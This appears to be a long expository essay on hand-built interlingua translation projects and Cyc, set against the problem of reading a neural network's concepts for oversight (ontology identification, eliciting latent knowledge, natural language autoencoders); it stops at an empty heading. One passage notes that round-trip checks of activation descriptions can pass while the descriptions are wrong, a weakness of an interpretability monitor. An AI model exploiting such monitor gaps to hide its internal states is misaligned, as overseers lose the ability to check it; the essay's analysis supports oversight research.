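# Interlingua translation projects and the mapping of AI concepts to human ones

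## Interlingua translation and the problem of reading a model's concepts

An interlingua is a language-neutral code for meaning. A translation program that uses one turns the source text into the code and then generates the target text from it, without comparing the two languages directly. From the 1960s to the 2010s, researchers in several countries built interlinguas by hand, and others tried to write down common-sense knowledge in one set of concepts that any program could use. They abandoned most of these general-purpose projects.

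People who want to oversee AI now face a similar task. A trained neural network computes with long lists of numbers that no programmer chose. To know what those numbers stand for, people have to map them to concepts they already understand. How much they can learn from the older translation projects depends on how those programs worked and why their builders gave them up.

### Direct, transfer and interlingua translation

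Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, a short history of the field, distinguishes three basic designs for a translation program: direct, transfer and interlingua. In *How MT Works*, a 1993 magazine article, the computational linguist Hovy shows how each design translates the same English sentence into German. Slightly shortened, the sentence is "Washington announced yesterday that each home will have an MT system", where MT stands for machine translation.

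A direct system replaces words and phrases using a lexicon that its builders write for one pair of languages in one direction, here English to German. If the lexicon lacks "home" and "MT system", the program leaves those words unchanged and produces "Washington ankündigte gestern dass jeder home wird haben ein MT system". Hovy calls the German horrible, but a German speaker can work out the sense. The lexicon grows fast because a pure direct system needs separate entries for "announce", "announces" and "announced".

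A transfer system analyses the sentence before translating it. A parser works out the grammatical structure, and rules written specifically for English and German rearrange that structure, moving the verb of the second clause to the end. A generator then supplies the right word forms, producing "Washington kündigte gestern an, dass jeder Haushalt ein MT-System haben wird." More ambitious transfer systems also analyse meaning. Their entry for "have" lists several senses, since a person has a car, an idea and a child in different ways, and the program chooses between them according to the kind of thing the object is. The builders need to include only as much analysis as the two languages require. "Washington" here means someone speaking for the US government, but German uses the city's name in the same way, so the program can keep the word unchanged.

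The analyser in an interlingual system has no information about the target language, which may use one verb for an announcement by a person and another for an official bulletin, so it must specify which kind is meant. Its output would roughly describe an act of announcing, by a speaker for the US government, on the day before the author wrote the text, with the content that every household will later possess one MT system. The past tense of "announced" becomes a relation between the event, the writing of the text and the author's point of view. Words such as "each" and "the" need a similar theory of how definite and how near an object is. Hovy called these theories "microtheories" and noted that no analyser yet contained many of them. Once the analyser has produced this representation, German and Japanese generators can each produce the sentence in their own language without any information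 about English.

This extra work was attractive because an interlingua reduces the number of modules needed to translate among many languages. Translating between n languages in every direction takes n(n − 1) transfer modules, one from each language into each of the others. With an interlingua, each language needs one module into the code and one out of it, or 2n in total. Three languages need six modules under either design, but four need 12 transfer modules or 8 interlingua modules, and 20 need 380 or 40. Adding a twenty-first language would take 40 new transfer modules but only two new interlingua modules.

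That count does not measure how hard each module is to write. Hutchins points out that an interlingua requires the analyser to resolve every ambiguity in the source text, so that translation into any language is possible, whereas a transfer system tackles only the ambiguities of the language in question. Hovy reports that most systems partly avoid this problem by letting the analyser fill in less detail, as long as the generator does not fail. Most builders still preferred transfer, which Kay (1997), in *Machine Translation*, attributed to the "sheer difficulty" of designing one interlingua for all languages and to the view that translation is comparative by nature. Kay also described transfer systems whose analysis goes so deep that little pair-specific work remains. These systems come close to an interlingua without any commitment to a code that fits all languages.

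### Activations, latent variables and ontologies

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Anthropic's article *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's Claude models take in words, process them as activations and produce words. Anyone with access to the network can print out these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they represent.

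A model's concepts may represent latent variables, which are quantities the model uses to explain its observations but does not observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die of unknown bias. An observer sees only the rolls, but the bias explains why sixes keep coming up. Once the observer knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help predict later ones. A second observer might instead track something like the position of a weight inside the die, and make exactly the same predictions. In general, two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell start from this difficulty, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine.

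In this field, an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person, program or model uses to describe the world. For the same pot of soup, a chemist's ontology might contain atoms and bonds while a cook's contains stock and simmering. Ontology identification is the task of finding how the concepts a model uses to describe the world correspond to ours.

Suppose a camera overlooks a loading bay, and engineers train a network to predict the second minute of a video from the first. During training, they only compare predicted pixels with recorded ones. To predict well, the network probably has to keep track of things that are temporarily out of view, such as a van behind a pillar, and it will do so in internal states that nobody has named. If a guard wants to know whether the van is still in the bay, the answer may be in those states, but the guard has no way to look it up.

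*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical easy case of translation. The network has one variable for every point in space, and the variable's value is whatever occupies that point. The person has a single variable for where an object is, with values such as "inside the building" or "out of the country". A short procedure can translate the network's variables into the person's by searching the points until it finds the object, then checking which of the person's options covers that point. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report and described its core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

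In practice, people do not have a list of the network's variables. *Ontology identification*, an article on the problem, considers a program that predicts the stream of bits from a webcam. People can understand the program's output by comparing it with what the webcam sends, but they have no similar way to interpret the rest of the program. Even if it contained a model of the webcam's surroundings accurate to the atom, they would not know where to find the model or what format it was in.

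The article adds that a correct mapping may not stay correct. For example, a program might represent each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and a programmer might count carbon by counting those objects. If the program later switches to a description in terms of protons and neutrons, the type-6 objects may disappear, although the carbon is still there. The programmer then has to redefine "carbon" as a nucleus with six protons and decide whether the heavier isotope carbon-14 counts. According to the article, such problems will probably arise well before any program discovers new physics, since a program may change its description merely because another one is more efficient.

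Christiano and colleagues considered several ways the two ontologies could fail to match. In one, people describe solid objects while the model describes atoms. They found this clean difference in physics useful as a mental picture but thought it unlikely. A model might also use higher-level abstractions that people lack, and predict social trends, for example, without representing what any individual believes. They were by far most worried about messy mismatches, in which parts of the computation have no short explanation in human terms. In 2021 they could not tell whether language models were already like this. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find, or that some of the processing might be quite alien.

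### How far the comparison goes

Reading a model's concepts can be compared to interlingua translation, with an activation as the source text, a shared set of concepts as the interlingua, and a human-readable report as the target text. The main weakness of the comparison is that people who speak both languages can check a translation, but nobody can independently read the activation to check the report. The model may also know things that people don't, so readers may be unable to confirm even a correct report.

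A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary of features. The dictionary serves as an interlingua, except that its entries come from training and people label them afterwards. A natural language autoencoder replaces this learned code with ordinary English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One language model, the activation verbaliser, writes an English description of an activation, and another model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. English is then both the interlingua and the report that people read. Using a natural language this way has a precedent in machine translation, where Hutchins lists natural languages, along with Esperanto and sets of basic meanings, among the possible bases for an interlingua.

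That design needs its second half because there is no bilingual speaker to check the translation. Anthropic says its researchers cannot directly check whether a description is accurate, because they do not know what the activation encodes. Instead, they reconstruct the activation from the description and count the description as good if the result is nearly the same as the original. But this round trip can succeed even when the translation in the middle is wrong. If a pair of dictionaries swaps "buy" and "sell" in both directions, a sentence about buying will come back intact even though its translation was about selling.

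Some evidence already supports this worry. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on the numbers, classified the same activations better than the describing model did. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

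Researchers can partly check these descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's article, compared descriptions with the text the model had been reading. The general theme was usually right, but some details were invented, such as a named king where the text mentioned only the dynasty. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked against a text in this way, so the researchers varied the input and looked at whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. This is evidence, but it is weaker than the judgment of someone who knows both languages.

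Another difficulty is that a model's concepts may involve knowledge that people lack. Speakers of human languages that divide the world differently can still have common ground. Hovy mentions the Dani of New Guinea, who have two colour words, one for dark and cool colours and one for light and warm ones, and asks how a customer would tell a Dani shopkeeper that the strawberry-red shirt is nicer than the pink one. The customer would have to point, but both people can see the shirts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives a case without that common ground. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. If a general concept lay behind the move, nobody has yet identified it.

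Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines have different concepts, so their paper is not evidence of how large the gap is. They also report that Schut and colleagues narrowed it in 2023 by extracting new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to four top grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some concepts that originate in machines, though this case involved only elite players.

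Machine translation now runs on trained networks. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), for example, used large language models for all 23 translation directions of a shared research test in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. The implications for reading a model's concepts depend on why the hand-built projects failed. They may have failed because people built them by hand, in which case a common code that a network learns from data could succeed. Or there may be no universal set of concepts, in which case a learned set is only one more way of dividing up the world. Or perhaps nobody needed a universal set. It reduces the number of translation modules only when there are many languages to connect, and an overseer with one question about one model needs only one translation, in one direction.

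## What the interlingua translation projects built and how they ended

The people who built interlingua systems have explained in some detail why they stopped. Some blamed the interlingua itself, and others blamed money, management or the arrival of statistical methods. Most of these accounts come from project leaders and their colleagues, so they are better evidence of what the builders found difficult than of how well the systems translated.

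### CETA's hybrid pivot

In about 1960 the French research agency CNRS founded the Centre d'Etudes pour la Traduction Automatique (CETA), with one group in Paris and another in Grenoble. The head of the Paris group soon decided that the obstacles to machine translation were insurmountable and resigned, and the group collapsed. Bernard Vauquois, who had trained in mathematics and astronomy, continued the work in Grenoble. *Bernard VAUQUOIS' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems* (Boitet, 1988), written by a later member of his team, traces the design to a comparison with compilers, which turn one computer program into another that computes the same function. A compiler does this without any description of the function. Vauquois thought a translation system could likewise change the form of a text while preserving its content.

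The Grenoble system translated Russian texts on mathematics and physics into French. As Hutchins describes it, the program first worked out the phrase structure of a Russian sentence, then which words depended on which, and finally a set of predicates with their arguments, called the "pivot". Vauquois intended the pivot's symbols for grammar and for relations such as agent, cause and consequence to suit any language, but its words were still Russian. A bilingual dictionary replaced them with French words before the program built a French sentence.

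Vauquois called this design a hybrid pivot. It tested only half of the interlingua idea, because the group never built a universal vocabulary. Boitet thought such a vocabulary would have been better in principle for a system with many languages, but also "quite difficult and costly to construct".

The team evaluated the system on more than 400,000 words of running text, or about 1,600 pages. Boitet first saw the results in October 1970 and was so impressed that a career in another field looked tempting. In a 1995 review of the field, *Factors for success (and failure) in Machine Translation*, Boitet judged that the results had been considerably better than what any Russian-English system produced at the time. Both assessments are a colleague's impressions, not scores. Nobody put the system into regular use. French researchers at the time could hardly imagine starting a company to sell a laboratory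 prototype, and the defence ministry's funding agency did not need the translations itself.

Vauquois nevertheless gave up the pivot in the early 1970s, partly because it kept the meaning of a sentence but not its wording. Boitet gives the example "many equations are solved by iteration", where good French turns the English passive into a reflexive verb ("beaucoup d'équations se résolvent par itération"). A generator that receives only predicates and arguments has no record of the passive, so it cannot make that choice. There was also no satisfactory universal description of tense, modality and aspect (whether an action is complete or still going on). To translate these well, the program had to compare the two languages directly, which an interlingua is supposed to make unnecessary.

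The program also made no use of partial analyses. If it could not work out a sentence's predicates and arguments, which was the hardest step, it rejected the sentence and translated it word for word. This problem would have become worse if the team had moved on to whole paragraphs, which a program needs to work out what pronouns refer to, because the analyser would have failed on some part of almost every paragraph.

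Vauquois's new group, GETA, switched to transfer and stopped discarding the intermediate results. Its programs attached several levels of analysis to a single tree, from phrase structure up to logical relations. When a program could not complete the top level for some part of a text, it translated that part from the next level down. A group at the University of Texas that had copied CETA's general approach ran into similar problems in the 1970s and also moved to transfer. Hutchins reports that by the mid-1970s most researchers thought transfer had better prospects.

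Some of these failures are stronger evidence against a common code than others. GETA overcame the all-or-nothing problem by keeping the shallower analyses, and an interlingual system could do the same. The missing description of tense and aspect is more serious because a common code would have to contain it.

### Eurotra, a transfer system

The Grenoble work influenced Eurotra, the European Community's attempt to translate among all its official languages. The Community launched it in December 1982, and it had effectively ended by 1992. Three of its former members, Arnold, des Tombe and Krauwer (2007), write in *MT in the 1970s and 1980s* that it "was designed to be a transfer system", so its failure was not the failure of an interlingua, though people sometimes group it with the interlingua projects.

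The project has some bearing on the question because its designers wanted the transfer step to be very simple, replacing words and doing nothing else, much as CETA's dictionary had done. The linguists working on each language therefore had to agree on how to represent everything except the words. They found that linguistic theory offered no accepted way to represent coordination, tense, modality or what pronouns refer to. At one point the national groups voted on whether scope, meaning which words a modifier applies to, was an important problem, and the majority decided that it was minor. Their example was "your free second cup of coffee", where a careless French translation suggests that the first cup was free too.

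Arnold and colleagues also recall software so slow that testing a set of grammar rules could take hours or days, and constant misunderstandings between people with different scientific training. The project never produced a working prototype. Boitet blamed majority votes on technical questions and an almost complete disregard for dictionaries. These other problems make it hard to tell how much of the failure came from the search for shared structures.

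### Distributed Language Translation

The Distributed Language Translation project (DLT) came from BSO, a software company in the Dutch city of Utrecht that employed Toon Witkam, an aeronautical engineer by training. In Witkam (2006), *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project*, he recalls thinking, while driving to work in the spring of 1979, that Esperanto could serve as the standard interface between all the languages of the European Community. Esperanto is a planned language with a very regular grammar. Witkam had never studied it and had to learn it.

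The plan was partly a response to slow computer networks. Engineers then expected transmission to remain the bottleneck, so a compact code was valuable. A student working with Witkam found a way to store the average Esperanto word in 19 bits, when a word usually took 40 to 48. Witkam proposed to divide the translation between two computers. The author's computer would translate the text into Esperanto and prompt the author to clarify anything ambiguous. The network would carry the Esperanto version, and each reader's computer would translate it automatically into the reader's language.

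Nobody would correct the translation at the receiving end, so any ambiguity left in the Esperanto could cause an error. In 1982 the European Commission gave BSO 100,000 ECU for a one-year feasibility study. (The ECU, the forerunner of the euro, was worth about $1.20 in the late 1980s.) Witkam spent the year collecting ambiguous sentence patterns and designing a modified Esperanto that would distinguish their readings. He also made *li*, which means "he" in ordinary Esperanto, gender-neutral and added a new word, *hi*, for "he".

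Three outside experts reviewed the 350-page report for the Commission, and all were positive. One of them agreed that the grammar it described was unambiguous. They also criticized the design for treating each sentence in isolation and warned that it might overwhelm authors with questions. Based on the study, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs agreed to pay 8 million guilders, or about 3 million ECU, for a six-year pilot project, and BSO promised the same amount. About ten people worked on the project full-time from 1984.

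#### The Melby Test

The study had concentrated on grammar. Alan Melby, a professor at Brigham Young University who had worked on a similar multilingual system since 1970, warned the team that his own group had made the same mistake. He expected words with several meanings to cause more trouble than sentence structure, especially because no editor would check the final text. On his advice, the team prepared for a blind test.

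In January 1987 the system translated four unseen English texts, containing 600 different content words, into French by way of Esperanto. Months earlier, the team had received a list of all these words, mixed with others so that they could hardly guess the subject. They could therefore add every necessary word without building a complete dictionary, but they did not know which sense of each word the texts would use. The judges ignored the grammar and compared only the word choices with those of professional translators.

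The team had written a program called SWESIL to choose between word senses, and by the end of 1986 it had 30,000 lines of code. It worked on the Esperanto version of a text. For each pair of words in which one depended on the other, it used a taxonomy of concepts and rules of inference to estimate how likely the combination was. Witkam says the system passed the test reasonably well, but gives no score. The result suggests that translating through Esperanto could often preserve word meanings. It is weaker evidence that a working service would succeed, because the service would have to handle words nobody had prepared it for.

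#### From unambiguous Esperanto to a bank of examples

In the second half of the pilot, the team decided that hand-written knowledge about concepts was not the solution. Victor Sadler, who had used Esperanto as his main working language for about 20 years, designed a replacement called the Bilingual Knowledge Bank. It was a large collection of texts and their human translations. Software would match each text with its translation at several levels, from whole sentences down to small groups of words, and work out which words depended on which.

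The program could also use the bank to measure how close two words are in meaning. To compare "tea" and "coffee", for example, it lists every verb that takes each word as its object, every preposition that goes with it, and so on. Both words appear as the object of "drink", "pour" and "spill", so the lists overlap heavily and the words count as close. To resolve an ambiguity, the program could look up how the human translator had handled similar cases in the bank. Sadler no longer needed a separate taxonomy, because the texts supplied the knowledge about the world.

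This changed the role of the interlingua. By the end of the pilot, the team had dropped almost all the modifications meant to make Esperanto unambiguous. Context could resolve the ambiguities, and ordinary Esperanto, unlike a special version, already had a body of texts and translations. Witkam concluded that Esperanto was "not the key issue in our technology any more", since a knowledge bank could link any two languages.

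He still saw some advantages in using Esperanto. Its regular grammar makes sentences easier to analyse, and using it as a hub reduces the number of banks. Twelve languages form 66 pairs, but linking each language to Esperanto takes only 12 banks. The same reduction had first made interlinguas attractive, but it no longer depends on a code that states every meaning explicitly.

#### The missing investor

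BSO could not turn the pilot into a product by itself. The team estimated that a starting collection of just 350,000 words per language would cost 1.7 million ECU, and each new subject field or type of text would need another collection. Building one would take at least eight full-time translators fluent in Esperanto and familiar with the terminology, who were scarce. Witkam considered setting up the production centre in Central or Eastern Europe, where there were more such translators.

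The estimated cost of the whole production phase ranged from 18 million ECU, for four languages and texts in a controlled vocabulary and grammar, to over 200 million ECU, for unrestricted translation among 12 languages, including Chinese and Japanese. The system was still expensive despite needing fewer modules, because most of the cost was in building and maintaining the language resources.

BSO approached Olivetti, the publisher Robert Maxwell, Rupert Murdoch's company and the computer maker DEC, among others, but none invested. The pilot ended in 1990 after BSO and the ministry had spent up to 6 million ECU. The remaining team did contract work for IBM for another year and then dispersed.

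Witkam's explanation is that the technology was largely ready but the money never came. Others disagree. Boitet was surprised that a commercial firm let its researchers switch to a completely different method in 1988 instead of trying to put the existing system to use. Krauwer, one of the Eurotra interviewees, thought that Esperanto only added to the problems and that data transmission, which had inspired the design, never became a central problem in machine translation. The team's change of direction counts against a perfectly explicit code, since its designers could have kept it and chose not to. It counts less clearly against a common intermediate language, which they would have kept.

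### Rosetta, the Japanese-led project and Pangloss

Jan Landsbergen's Rosetta project, at the electronics company Philips in Eindhoven, translated between English, Dutch and Spanish using Montague grammar, a theory in which the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and the rules that combine them. The interlingua recorded the steps by which a sentence acquired its meaning. Translation worked because the grammars were isomorphic, with each step in one matching a step in the others, so the linguists had to write the grammars together. Arnold and colleagues admired the design but thought it impossible for a project like Eurotra, where groups in different countries worked independently. Rosetta had ended by the mid-1990s.

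In the mid-1980s Japan started an interlingua project with partners in China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, under the Center of the International Cooperation for Computerization. Hutchins called its approach ambitious. The system was to use knowledge of a text's subject to resolve ambiguities. Work on it was still going on in 1995.

Pangloss was an American project of the early 1990s, in which Hovy took part. New Mexico State University supplied the analyser for Spanish, Carnegie Mellon University the interlingua, and the University of Southern California the generator for English. According to Language Industry Monitor's *PANGLOSS* (1993), the system would rely on a network of 100,000 concepts, which the researchers were building partly by merging a learner's dictionary with WordNet, a database of English word senses. Algorithms matched definitions in the two sources, and people checked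 the results.

The US defence research agency ARPA funded both Pangloss and a purely statistical system at IBM, and tested its translation projects every year. Pangloss had achieved relatively high quality in narrow fields and now had to widen its coverage, but the yearly tests left little time to build the necessary dictionaries. IBM's system, which learned from the Canadian parliament's records in English and French, achieved wide coverage early and was slightly ahead in 1993. Hovy complained that ARPA was funding the team to develop a system before anyone understood enough about style, intention or the structure of a conversation. The comparison also depended on the language pair, because few languages had a collection of translated texts like Canada's.

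### The Universal Networking Language

The United Nations University in Tokyo began work on the Universal Networking Language (UNL) in 1996 to let people read and publish information in their own languages. *Some Lexical Issues of UNL* (Boguslavsky, 2002) names H. Uchida, of the university's Institute of Advanced Studies, as UNL's developer. According to the UNL Archive's *The UNL Programme (1996-2015)*, about 200 specialists took part in the early years, mostly at universities and research institutes around the world. Each of 15 language centres wrote a dictionary and grammar rules to connect its language to UNL. By around 2000, the dictionaries contained between 50,000 and 200,000 words each.

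#### How the notation works

UNL represents a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, called "universal words", and labelled links between them show relations such as agent, object or place. Attributes on the nodes add information such as tense or politeness. The 2005 specification had 44 relations, 72 attributes and more than 63,000 universal words.

In its readable form, a universal word is an English headword followed by a restriction in brackets that narrows its meaning. Under the rules in UNL Archive's *How to create a UW*, three senses of the English word "orange" would look like this:

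- `orange(icl>fruit)` is the fruit. The label *icl* means "is a kind of".
- `orange(icl>tree)` is the tree that bears it.
- `orange(aoj>color)` is the colour, as in "an orange shirt". The label *aoj* means "is an attribute of".

A Spanish generator needs the distinction between fruit and tree because Spanish calls the fruit *naranja* and the tree *naranjo*. In the notation of 2005, "Peter ate an orange" would come out roughly as follows:

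```
agt(eat(agt>thing,obj>thing).@entry.@past, Peter(iof>person))
obj(eat(agt>thing,obj>thing).@entry.@past, orange(icl>fruit).@indef)
```

The first line makes Peter the agent of the eating, and the second makes the orange its object. The restriction on "eat" means that one thing eats another, and *iof* marks Peter as an instance of a person. The attributes put the event in the past, mark "eat" as the main concept of the sentence, and show that the orange is not a particular one already mentioned.

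The rules allow no ambiguity, so whoever encodes "The girls saw the boy with the telescope" has to decide who had the telescope. Encoders replace pronouns with the nouns they stand for and figures of speech with their plain meaning, so "John devoured thousands of books" becomes a statement that John read many books eagerly. "Peter killed John" and "John was killed by Peter" have the same representation, even though the list of attributes includes one for the passive. Vauquois had abandoned the pivot because of a similar loss of wording. The UNL programme treated this loss as an advantage, because the code was meant to express the writer's meaning, and a translation could use different words.

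UNL Archive's *Universal Words* describes universal words as "capable of being used and understood by all", but UNL's designers did not claim that every language has a word for each one. The dictionary accepts a concept if at least one language has a word for it, and a separate Knowledge Base links that concept to others. If the target language has no word for it, the generator can use those links to produce a description. A smaller core dictionary contains only concepts that, as far as the compilers could tell, every language has a word for.

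#### Why the English headwords matter

The United Nations wanted a code that would favour no member state's language, so the English headwords were awkward. The UNL Center replied that the headwords were arbitrary labels. On this view, `apple(icl>fruit)` gets its meaning entirely from the Knowledge Base and could be replaced by a number. Later versions of UNL did give each concept a nine-digit code, and the readable name could vary between languages. One example in the UNL Archive uses an Arabic name for "cat". But people creating a new universal word were still asked to give its name as people normally translate it into English, "for the time being".

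The UNDL Foundation took over the programme in 2001. Ronaldo Martins, who worked there, argued in *Knowledge Vertices in XUNL* (2012) that English had influenced the list of concepts as well as their names. The Knowledge Base had separate entries for the spellings "behavior" and "behaviour". It also distinguished "begin", "commence" and "start", although other languages may not divide that meaning the same way. If the headwords had been mere labels, two spellings should not have produced two concepts. Replacing the words with numbers would not remove the duplicates, because each entry would still get its own number.

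Martins argued that if UNL kept the extra entries because no two words mean exactly the same thing, it would also have to include every word of every language, since words in different languages never match perfectly either. The Knowledge Base would then become too large to maintain.

Other problems came from the people who classified the concepts. They had put "cat" under "feline" but "tiger" directly under "mammal", and made "book" an abstract thing and "landscape" a concrete one. At one point "thing" was a kind of event, which was a kind of abstract thing. Martins saw these choices as personal judgments that people could dispute forever. Outside the UNL Center, many users avoided the fine classifications and wrote restrictions such as `book(icl>thing)`. These are too vague for a translator to know whether the "book" is something to read, a set of accounts or a strip of stamps. Portuguese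 uses different words for these. Boguslavsky also found that groups in different countries had begun to use the code differently.

Martins thought the code could be repaired, but only by changing it so much that it would no longer be UNL. He proposed a successor, XUNL, that would keep the graphs but use numbers for the concepts and a single entry for each set of synonyms.

#### How the programme ended

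The UNDL Foundation, based in Geneva, struggled to find steady funding. In the mid-2000s it could no longer support the language centres at their earlier level and concentrated on smaller projects, such as encoding an online encyclopedia of environmental and other sciences. From 2009 it received new funding, especially from the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development, and the Library of Alexandria became a partner. The foundation completely rebuilt its software and let volunteers add to the dictionaries online.

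By December 2015 the programme had over 2,000 users and more than 2 million dictionary and grammar entries, covering over 100 languages. Funding ran out again that year. UNL Archive attributes this to the shift from hand-written rules to statistical methods, which drew funds away from projects like UNL. The foundation closed most of its projects, could not keep its staff, and formally dissolved in 2024.

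The size of the dictionaries does not show how well UNL translated, and the Archive's history includes no measure of quality. Martins reports that in 2012 people were still doing the encoding with help from software, while the generation of text from finished graphs was automatic. People therefore still had to analyse the source text completely, which is the step an interlingua makes hardest. More funding might have paid for software that could do this analysis, but the programme's results do not show whether more funding would have been enough.

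## Cyc and the attempts at a universal ontology

The UNL dictionaries recorded concepts so that programs could translate sentences. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wanted a program that could also reason with its concepts. In 1984 Lenat and Mary Shepherd began building Cyc, a collection of the common-sense knowledge that people take for granted and rarely write down. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

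Lenat thought that programs needed a great deal of knowledge about the world before they could learn much or understand ordinary language, but that they could not acquire this knowledge on their own without learning or reading. He concluded that people would have to enter about a million assertions by hand. After that, from the mid-1990s, Cyc would have enough knowledge to help collect the rest. Lenat recalled that he and Shepherd had expected to fail but saw no alternative.

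### How Cyc stored and used an assertion

In one of Lenat's examples, Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator must call it *mizu* (cold water) the first time and *yu* (hot water) the second, even though the English sentence does not mention the temperature.

Cyc stored knowledge as statements in formal logic. In a simplified notation, three assertions are enough to work out the second word:

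```
water(w) & kettle(k) & in(w, k) & whistles(k)  →  boiling(w)
boiling(w)  →  hot(w)
hot(w) & pouredAtOnce(w)  →  hotAfterPouring(w)
```

Here *w* stands for any quantity of water and *k* for any kettle. According to the sentence, the water is in the kettle and the kettle whistles. The first rule implies that the water is boiling, and the second implies that it is hot. Mary pours it straight away, so the third rule implies that it is still hot when it reaches the cup. The translator should therefore write *yu*.

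Such rules hold only by default. If Mary had let the kettle stand for an hour, there would be an argument against *yu* as well as one for it, and Cyc was designed to compare such arguments. Lenat's team first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty. This became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fourth decimal place could decide which rule applied. The team switched to statements such as "A is less likely than B".

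The team also replaced the language it used for assertions. The first version described each concept with a form with slots to fill in. This format was awkward for facts that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for beliefs about what someone else wants. The new language was based on predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects, properties and relations.

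By 1995, after a person-century of work, Cyc contained about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-entered axioms. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, gives the totals after 40 years as 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Having 30 times as many rules did not mean that Cyc contained 30 times as much knowledge, because one general rule can replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc included about a thousand occupations. A single rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other made it unnecessary to add a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

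### From one pool of assertions to microtheories

At first, the team tried to word every assertion so that it did not depend on context, and put all of them into one common pool. Lenat's examples show why this was difficult. "You can usually see people's noses" is true in everyday life, and "You cannot see anything" is true in total darkness. If both are in the pool and someone asks whether Anna can see Ben's nose, the first assertion implies that she can and the second that she can't. Nothing in the pool indicates that the second applies only in the dark. In standard logic, any other statement would also follow from this contradiction.

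One repair is to write the conditions into each assertion. For example, Anna can see Ben's nose if there is enough light, she is awake and not blind, he is not wearing a scarf, and so on. But thousands of other assertions depend on the same conditions, and it is hard to be sure that any list is complete.

The team instead grouped assertions into microtheories, stating once for each group the assumptions under which its assertions hold. (Hovy used "microtheory" for the theories of tense or definiteness that an interlingua would need.) The everyday microtheory assumes that people are healthy and sighted and that there is enough light, while another assumes total darkness. Both assertions about seeing can then stay unchanged.

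Cyc could still use knowledge from one microtheory in another. When it imported an assertion, it added as a condition any assumption the new context did not share. In the dark, the assertion about noses becomes "If there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses". That is true in the dark too, and it no longer contradicts "You cannot see anything".

By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of these contexts, for situations such as weddings, camping trips and shopping in a supermarket. Some covered the same subject in different ways. For time, Lenat's team wrote several models, each in its own context, that together covered the common cases. The team did not look for one general theory of time or causality because philosophers had argued about both for millennia. Foxvog, a former ontologist at Cyc's developer, Cycorp, explains that users create a context for their project and choose which theories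 and data to include. The context for a religion includes that religion's theories of the supernatural.

With this change Lenat gave up on a single set of universally true statements but kept a single vocabulary. That vocabulary may be less universal than it looks, because the meaning of "before" in a program depends on the assertions that use the word, and two models of time may give it somewhat different meanings. People also had to write rules connecting the contexts, which Lenat compared to the individually made joints between plates of armour. Writing such rules is closer to transfer than to an interlingua, but Lenat saw the arrangement as a strength because each context could be small and solid while the whole system stayed flexible.

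### Whether Cyc failed

In 1990 *CYC*, Lenat and Guha's report on the project's first five years, argued that it might be finished in another five. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was nearing completion and that he had high hopes for machine learning and language understanding over the next decade. Liu concludes that Cyc "has failed to reach intellectual maturity, and may never will". Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence, and thought that Cycorp's secrecy and isolation had worsened its problems.

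The results Lenat described were more modest than the original aim. Several applications were running in 1995, at least as prototypes. One filled in a user's table by working out what the columns meant and finding the entries in various databases. Another looked for records that violated common sense, such as employees whose hire dates came before their birth dates.

Cyc later had paying users. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic sought its help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Lucid, a company selling applications of Cyc, worked with the clinic to find patients for medical studies. Doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial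 window" (a pericardial window is a kind of heart surgery). The program was meant to find suitable patients and show its reasoning for each choice.

For this, Lucid had to add new information to Cyc and build a new interface. The project is therefore better evidence that Cyc's methods could be useful in a chosen field than that its general concepts were enough on their own. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context and reasoning at scale, have affected most people's lives. If so, Cyc succeeded as research even though it never became the universal store of common sense that Lenat had planned.

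Cyc was also a test of logical reasoning, so its failure does not show that its concepts were wrong. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the basic idea as encoding knowledge in statements of logic and piecing them together to reach conclusions. Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A program may have all the concepts and assertions it needs and still take too long to find the right chain of assertions among millions. Lenat's team accepted that Cyc would miss some valid conclusions in exchange for speed and a richer language. Late in life, Lenat proposed combining an engine like Cyc with large language models.

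This reply is reasonable, but if Cyc's poor results are little evidence against shared concepts, its commercial successes are also little evidence for them. Because Cycorp's own staff chose the concepts, Cyc could not show whether people working independently would choose the same ones.

### The search for one top-level ontology

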